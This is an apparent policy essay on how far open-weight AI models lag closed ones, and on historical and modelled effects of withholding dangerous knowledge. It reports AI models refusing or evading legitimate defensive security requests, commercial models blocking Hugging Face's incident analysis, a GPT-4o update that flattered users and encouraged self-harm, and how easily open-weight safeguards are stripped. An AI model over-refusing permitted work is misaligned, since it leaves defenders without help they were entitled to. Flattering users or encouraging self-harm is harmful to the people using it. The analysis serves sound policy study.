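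For the second figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test is generous because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The difference between three months and four is weak evidence of a trend, since one figure averages almost three years and the other covers five months.

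AISI measured hacking ability separately. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. In one network, an attack takes 32 steps and, AISI thinks, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In that network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to them.

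In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's own estimate for hacking, based on the newer GLM-5.3. AISI returned to the subject in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares an open-weight model whose weights came out in November with a closed model from June and concludes that the gap has broadly held.

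| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
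| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag also depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, by Raschka's count, and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had come out by then.

All these figures understate how far ahead the labs are, because they count from the day a closed model was released. Suppose a lab uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model catches up four months after that. The measured lag is four months, but the lab has had the capability for eight. A model that the lab never releases, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, is not counted. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to improve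 scores on the public ones.

Estimates of when a *rival lab* catches up have a smaller error in the other direction, because Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights and may have had a better model.

### Compute as a barrier

A group can make little use of an idea it can't afford to carry out. Compute, the computing power for training and running models, is very unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) and MiniMax combined.

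Compute also helps labs find ideas. Pachocki writes that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute". Compute contributes directly because researchers have to test each idea, and labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Rich labs also hire the best researchers, which could contribute to the correlation. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size. DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it had much less compute but still invented widely noticed ways to save it.

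Some ideas are also more useful to labs with more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. Suppose, with invented figures, that one lab has ten times as much compute as another. If a published method makes both labs three times as efficient, the larger lab is still ahead by a factor of ten. But if the method doubles efficiency at the smaller lab's scale and multiplies it by five at the larger lab's, publishing it widens the gap to a factor of 25.

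Labs that copy others still need to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests they can't learn everything they need from others. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep working during that time.

For these reasons Epoch AI doubts that labs with a tenth of the compute can fully compete at the frontier. Such labs have still lagged by only a few months, because matching what the leaders released half a year ago takes much less compute than matching what they have today. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, just below the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much compute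 to train.

The barrier can weaken or strengthen. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which export rules allow because they cover chip sales but not remote use. Anthropic believes that closing these routes and stopping distillation could give American labs a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lead might also grow without such measures as frontier labs use their larger supply of compute to run AI systems that do research. Tang Jie, of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

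### How long a secret lasts

Other frontier labs are likely to catch up first, and secrecy may not delay them at all. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Capabilities Index, and that Google was closer to them than at any time since February. These labs have the compute to act on a hint within weeks, and they may already be running the same experiments.

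A well-funded lab with perhaps a tenth of the first lab's compute has recently needed roughly three to seven months to match a capability after its release, depending on the capability and the test. The delay from discovery also includes the time the first lab kept the capability to itself. If that lab never lets outsiders use the model, they can't distill it, and the delay may be longer still.

People who can't train a large model depend on someone else to publish one. After that, they need only the hardware to run it, which they can rent. If the model is small enough, they can use their own computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

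A secret that no outsider suspects might last longer than any of these figures suggest. The best example is OpenAI's early work on reasoning models, but that was in 2023, and two companies have since disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month.

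## What earlier attempts at scientific secrecy achieved

AI labs have not kept secrets from one another long enough to show what well-kept secrets achieve. Scientists in other fields have tried secrecy, and the records of several attempts are now open. Physicists tried to keep quiet about nuclear fission from 1939, British codemakers hid an important invention in the 1970s, and in 2011 an American advisory board asked for cuts to two papers on bird flu. The useful questions about each attempt are what people withheld, who agreed to withhold it, how long the secret lasted, and whether secrecy changed the danger or only who faced it first.

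### Szilard's appeal for silence

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more of the same kind. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Szilard then suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

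In December 1938, German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Szilard, by now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, promising to cable him if the physicists in New York reached an agreement. No cable came for weeks, and in March 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

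The Columbia group had found the same thing. It asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers, and Szilard's friends sent the Paris team a proposal. Physicists would still submit papers to get credit for being first, but journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Joliot-Curie refused. In April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and the Columbia group let its own papers go to print.

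The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed Joliot-Curie's refusal to join a pact against publishing to a single letter that had already been published. Weart found more reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and wanted funding for nuclear power, which would be harder to get if others published first. His team doubted that everyone would keep the pact. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and assumed laboratories everywhere were doing the same experiment.

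People still give most of these reasons for thinking that release policy makes no difference. The last one was wrong, because only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. But the idea of a chain reaction was not hard to find once fission was known. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week of each other. Silence could probably have delayed the measurement without preventing others from having the idea.

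The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous for this reason. But British research later showed that a bomb was feasible and helped push the United States into a full-scale program, so secrecy in 1939 might have delayed both the Allied bomb and German research.

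American physicists began withholding fission research in 1940. That spring, at Szilard's urging, Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Louis Turner, at Princeton, held back a paper suggesting that reactors could make a new element, later called plutonium, that would undergo fission. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others privately. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. The government took no part, and the United States was not yet at war.

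Turner's idea did not stay secret for long. Two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related result in June 1940, and by Ord's account German scientists worked out the plutonium route in July. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) say in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the Berkeley paper put the German scientists on the right track. Soviet scientists could have read the same paper but took no notice of it until 1943, when spies told them about plutonium.

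### The dispute about graphite

For a long time, the carbon measurement was the best example of a secret that mattered. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow down neutrons, and the main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German program relied on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thought the American figure would have exposed Bothe's mistake, and that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Cameron Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020) still described Bothe's result as an error.

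Park, Herzele and Koeth reject this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that the Americans and the Germans had relied on the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. After correction, Bothe's graphite was still worse than any that Fermi's group had considered, because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and could commandeer a large manufacturer to process it. Germany had no such material and was short of what it needed even for steel. Reed has since changed his view, and in a 2026 article he, Popp and de Klerk call the choice of heavy water correct.

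The secret figure may also have been less useful than Szilard supposed. Park and colleagues think errors in the experiment made it so low. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had already predicted the same value, and another German physicist worked out within months that boron could explain part of Bothe's result.

It is less clear whether Germany could have made purer graphite. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, German scientists worked out further refining steps, but the army refused to pay for trials. Park and colleagues think Germany could not have built a graphite reactor in any case. If trials could have succeeded, news of an encouraging American result might have persuaded the army to fund them, so keeping that result secret would have done some good.

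Germany also lacked a serious bomb program, and Popp and colleagues argue that it never started one. They cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime nuclear effort, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, cost about $2 billion. They think Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs at best, and only if it had started in earnest by about mid-1940. The historian Mark Walker, by contrast, thinks the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Reed (2025) reviews Walker's latest book in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* and blames poor coordination, low priority and limited resources, among other things. Whichever account is right, American publications could have removed few of these obstacles.

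### What the Soviet Union learned

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals, and he concluded from this silence that there must be a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to The New York Review of Books.

Soviet spies obtained a British report on how to build an atomic bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the Soviet government did nothing with the report at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected disinformation. The physicist Klaus Fuchs later gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb from inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that built it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used that design.

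Nobody knows exactly how much time this saved. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years, and a profile of Holloway by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives his view as "months or even years". Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly. The Soviet program was also short of uranium. Its head, Igor Kurchatov, reportedly thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and so knew a good deal about the bomb, but it did not test one until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

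Stolen secrets could also mislead. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but the ideas did not work. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists kept trying to make one of these designs work until early 1954, although they had tested a different design of their own in the meantime.

Ord considers the fact that a bomb was feasible one of the most important secrets, because governments had hesitated to spend so much on something that might never work. The United States revealed that secret by bombing Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin made the bomb a top priority. That month, the US government also published Smyth's history, partly to make clear what its scientists could and could not discuss. A later printing left out a sentence about a problem with reactors. Soviet readers compared the two versions and learned from the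 deletion that the problem was important.

American secrecy probably did delay the Soviet bomb, since spies missed some information and took time to get the rest. It helped give the United States a four-year monopoly. It did not prevent a nuclear standoff, which Bohr and others had hoped to avoid by telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. Holloway once shared Bohr's view but came to doubt that Stalin would have cooperated.

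### The invention that GCHQ kept to itself

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally had to share a secret key beforehand. Distributing these keys was difficult for the British armed forces in the 1960s. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved that two people could in principle do without a shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption, an idea now called public-key cryptography. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that he left the search for a practical method to colleagues because his number theory was weak.

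In 1973 Clifford Cocks found a method of encrypting messages with a public number. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, *N*. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. Anyone may know *N*, but recovering the message takes the two primes, which are extremely hard to find from *N* if they are large enough. A few months later a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a different method, and afterwards a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key in public.

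Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman knew nothing of this when they published the general idea in 1976, along with a method almost identical to Williamson's simpler one. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the method now called RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, which also lets the sender raise the message to powers other than *N*.

GCHQ had the idea to itself for about six years and Cocks's method for a little over three. This is a good test of how long a secret can last when outsiders have no hint of it. The secret lasted longer than the recent lags between AI models, but outsiders still found it without spies or unusual equipment.

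GCHQ's staff worked in secret as a matter of course, so it did not have to persuade anyone to join a pact. Ellis explains that most scientists gain by publishing, whereas a code is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that GCHQ did not disclose the work until 1997. For about two decades, then, it was hiding only that it had been first. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that the US National Security Agency also claimed to have made the discovery early.

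GCHQ gained little from its head start. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency considered using his method but decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. GCHQ also missed one of the main uses, digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* notes that these never occurred to the British inventors, who had soldiers in mind rather than businesses. Schneier also says they did not see their invention as a way around the problem of distributing keys, but Ellis's account contradicts this, since it starts with that problem. Diffie and Hellman's version became a foundation of internet security.

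An intelligence agency might fear that other countries would use public-key cryptography to make their codes harder to break, though it is not dangerous in the way a bomb is. Keeping it secret can have delayed that use by a few years at most, and it delayed the benefits for everyone else by about as long.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, people began to worry about misuse only that September, when Fouchier presented his results at a scientific meeting. By then the work was done and other scientists had heard about it.

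*Science* and *Nature* were due to publish the papers. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that they leave out important details. Only selected scientists would receive the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board could not order anyone to comply, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the NIH agreed with the board and both journals held the papers back. The journals also agreed in principle to the cuts, on condition that the government set up a way to share the details.

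Meanwhile, scientists stopped the research itself for 60 days to allow a security review and later extended the moratorium, according to Patexia's *Research on altered H5N1 virus uncensored*. In the terms used for AI, this was a pause, whereas the board had asked for withholding.

On March 30, 2012, the board reversed itself. NSABB (2012) unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, but split 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The head of the NIH gave two reasons: the information would help people watch for dangerous flu strains, and the revised papers did not appear to enable direct misuse. Kawaoka said that new data on H5N1 in the wild had also clarified the threat, as Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* recounts.

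The request for cuts stood for less than four months, and the journals never had to carry it out, so we can't learn from the dispute whether leaving out the details would have made anyone safer. It does show how hard it is to restrict a finished result once other scientists have heard about it and some of them have good reasons to want the details.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Model weights are harder to contain than a bomb design was, because a group that steals them needs only hardware to run them, while a country that stole a bomb design still had to find uranium and build factories. Training methods are more like the fission secrets, because most groups lack the computing power to use them. But the leading labs have it, and for them a rival's method may be closer to Cocks's discovery, which any good mathematician could have made and used.

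The number of people who must agree is also different. Breit's scheme worked because the editors of a few journals controlled nearly everything that American physicists published, and two journals were handling the bird flu papers. AI companies can publish on their own websites without an editor's approval. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, not many more than the groups that mattered in 1939, when one refusal was enough to break up Szilard's plan.

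Commercial incentives both help and hinder secrecy. Szilard worried that young physicists who didn't publish would lose their chance to make a name, and he suggested paying them extra. AI companies already pay their researchers well and have their own reasons to keep methods from competitors. But they also make money by selling access to their models, which reveals what the models can do. GCHQ had nothing to sell and could hide even the existence of its invention.

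Based on the success of Soviet spying, Ord guesses that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI lab's key ideas would reach rivals within two months to two years. A lab that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would then have almost no time to make it safe, so he wants safety research to go on alongside the rest. He concedes that the Soviet Union had unusually good spies, many of whom helped it out of conviction. AI companies may face fewer spies of that kind, but rivals can also learn from the products these companies sell openly.

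None of these secrets concerned a machine that could act against its makers. The bird flu dispute comes closest, because the NSABB feared an accidental release from a laboratory as well as terrorism. Redacting the papers might have kept other laboratories from repeating the work, but the two that had done it already had the viruses.

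## When withholding a model reduces misuse, and when it does not

Misuse depends on release more directly than loss of control does. A criminal who wants to use a model has to log in, download it or steal it, and the lab can prevent the first two by withholding it.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cover misuse at length but leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI), which publishes its models' weights and so has an interest in that judgment. The lack of evidence is also weak reassurance because the models are so new.

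Withholding a model prevents misuse only by people who can't get the same capability elsewhere. It also keeps the model from people who would have used it for protection. The effect of withholding therefore depends on whom it delays and for how long.

### Would attackers get the knowledge anyway?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 the year before, and both sides of the dispute over that decision had borrowed their arguments from computer security. In that field, researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and publish the flaw once there has been time for a fix.

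Publication makes less difference to attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from other attackers, and to those who can't use it, perhaps because they lack money or equipment. The attackers who gain most can apply a result but not discover it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the lab publishes. A paper is most useful to skilled groups that came close to having the idea themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and weights help those that can't afford to train a model.

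A lab might also reason that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think the lab should disregard this and ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each of five labs could excuse its release by pointing to the other four. This is good advice for setting a common rule, but a lab can't use it to predict what its restraint will achieve if the other four publish.

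How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether a good defense exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send out the fix automatically. Defense is harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

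Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publication would help misuse more than it would help prevent it. They considered only security, not the scientific and economic benefits of openness.

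AI models can now find and fix software flaws themselves, so part of the problem is again one of software security, where defenders do best. But *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can also now turn a published fix into a working attack in hours, down from days or weeks.

### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these considerations mathematically. In the model, a lab has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defense, and three kinds of outsiders might use it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, will look for a substitute if they can't get the original. Opportunists would misuse the system if it were easy to get, but they won't go to much trouble for it. Defenders are the many organizations and software maintainers that would use it for protection.

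Adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Its average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months.

If a group has several independent routes to a substitute for a withheld model, their success rates add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adversary can succeed by theft at a rate of 0.5 a year, by distillation at 0.5, and by waiting for a foreign release at 1. The total rate is 2 a year, so the average wait is six months. If the lab stops distillation completely, the total falls to 1.5 and the average wait grows by two months, to eight.

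Commey then adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries have the higher rate. In the paper's main example, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and defenders 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Adversaries get the capability about four and a half months earlier on average, but defenders still get it first in about 42% of cases.

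It doesn't follow that the lab should release the system, because release gives the capability to everyone who would otherwise still lack it. At the rates above, those still without it after one year would be 39% of sophisticated adversaries, 50% of defenders and nearly all opportunists, who have hardly any other way to get it. If the system is equally useful to everyone, release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists the most. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much damage opportunists can do with the system.

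Defenders may also be the faster group. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, release then adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders'. Such a lead is plausible for a large technology company protecting its own platform, but less so for a small hospital.

The case against withholding a model is strongest when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, because withholding then deprives defenders of a tool without hindering that state. Withholding could still be justified by the misuse it prevents among everyone else. Even in this case, the strong claim that release policy doesn't change the danger is true of that one state at most.

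The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a rival lab publishes an AI system's weights, both can download them on the same day. They then differ in whether they can run the system. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, and a state agency can get those much more easily than a small hospital can.

### Weights that nobody can recall

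A lab that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the hosted model flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

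This matters more because pre-release tests are unreliable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A lab that waits may learn something that changes its decision. Zhang also finds that developers often don't make clear which attackers they are testing for. A test showing that a model gives experts little help may not show how much it would help a beginner.

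Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can take very little work. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most people don't need to do this themselves, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, since users can't easily restore what a model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that this greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether this filtering can work for hacking, because attacking a system and defending it require very similar knowledge.

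Commey's model treats the inability to recall released weights as a one-time loss. It also gives removable safeguards some value, because they may stop opportunists even if experts get around them. In the main example, the safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The 62% figure seems too high if copies with the safeguards removed are easy to find.

### A head start for defenders

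A lab can also give a model to selected defenders first and to everyone else later. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first had security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and finally released the weights.

Such a head start achieves its purpose only if the defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ the length of the head start in years. Commey's formula for the chance of success is

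μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if they had unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two sides finishes within the head start.

Suppose defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 a year, the value Commey assumes, and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year. Defenders then need about five months on average, and adversaries need six. With unlimited time, defenders would finish first in 2.5/4.5, or about 56%, of cases. With a head start of half a year, the chance that at least one side finishes within that time is 1 − e^(−2.25), or about 0.89. Multiplying the two gives defenders about a 50% chance of deploying before adversaries find a substitute and before the head start ends.

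| Defenders' rate, μ | Adversaries' rate, λ | Head start | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | Half a year | 50% |
| 2.5 | 2 | One year | 55% |
| 5 | 2 | Half a year | 69% |
| 0.5 | 4 | One year | 11% |

Doubling the head start from half a year to a year adds only five percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed adds almost 20 points. The last row is Commey's own example of a head start that looks long but is nearly useless. The defenders need two years on average and the adversaries three months, so even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine.

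The formula may understate the benefit of short head starts. A constant rate of 2 a year implies that 15% of adversaries have a substitute within a month. If adversaries mostly wait for someone to publish an equally good model, the delay may be closer to a fixed period, like the four-to-seven-month lags in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute measured. If every adversary had to wait exactly six months, the chance in the first row would rise from 50% to 71%. On the other hand, the formula covers only one typical deployment. It leaves out how many of the systems at risk belong to the selected defenders, and it assumes that none of those defenders leaks the model.

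Landolt and colleagues are more optimistic about head starts. In their model, defenders have to find a flaw, write, test and send out a fix, and wait for users to install it. Attackers only need to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the fix. When both sides got each new AI model at the same time, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving only defenders early access did help. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders first, the best head start was 24 weeks.

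This result depends on adversaries staying one generation of AI models behind throughout the 24 weeks, with no thefts and no equivalent release by a rival. With the same 168 days and rates of 2.5 and 2, Commey's formula gives only about a 49% chance that protection arrives in time. Landolt and colleagues also had no measurements of how often each step of an attack or defense succeeds, and instead used estimates from five simulated security experts, all played by GPT-5.1.

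In biology, defense may be too slow for any realistic head start. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open weights, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI might let people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. If protection takes three years on average and adversaries need six months, even an unlimited head start succeeds only one time in seven. Withholding the model could still reduce misuse by keeping the capability from opportunists and making it harder for others to get, but the lab would have to keep withholding it until a defense existed.

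### Which policy comes out best

Commey scores four policies by their overall benefit to society, in arbitrary units. The first column of figures gives each policy's score with the main example's inputs. The second gives how often each policy scored highest when Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of combinations where it was best |
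|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, with no release of weights | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the range Commey allowed for each input, so the 18.3% in the last column is not the probability that withholding weights is right. When only the ranges changed, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. With the wider ranges, it was almost level with safeguarded open weights, which were best in 33.4%.

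All the inputs are assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would depend on a public release. The main example also gives safeguarded open weights more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, to reflect factors such as privacy, competition and local control. In the other direction, it applies a penalty to open weights because they can't be recalled, but none to controlled access for comparable disasters, such as an attacker taking over the provider. Someone who disagrees with these choices could get a different ranking from the same equations.

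The model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The speed of sophisticated adversaries had a smaller effect. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. On these assumptions, the harm less capable people would do with the technology matters more to the decision than whether foreign governments will get it anyway, a point often raised in debates about release.

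All four policies let some people outside the lab use the model, since even controlled access admits approved users. Landolt and colleagues also include a complete embargo, which gives defenders no head start because it leaves both them and attackers with the previous model.

### When defenders can't get help

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how restrictions can hold defenders back. The company's investigators wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the attacking agents had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code. The investigators then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually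 have taken days. Running the model there also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Hugging Face had access to the commercial models, but their makers' restrictions on use hindered the investigation as much as withholding the models would have. The company found a substitute quickly because Z.AI had published GLM-5.2 the month before and Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run it, which many victims would lack. Nobody has compared the investigation with one that used no AI or a less restricted commercial model, so it is hard to say how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

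People drew different lessons from this. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a suitable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further and called for all defenders to have more powerful, unrestricted models. In Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

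Sacks has a point about attackers who can run GLM-5.2, since a refusal from an American model hinders them little. But a refusal may stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large open-weight model. The best closed models are also some months ahead of open-weight ones, so removing their safeguards would give attackers abilities that no open-weight model yet has.

Other defenders had met such refusals before Hugging Face did. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending computer systems in a national competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them or gave vague or evasive answers. This rate rose to 18.9% for requests about responding to an intrusion and 34.3% for requests about analyzing malicious software. The three models date from 2024, so these figures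 may not apply to current ones.

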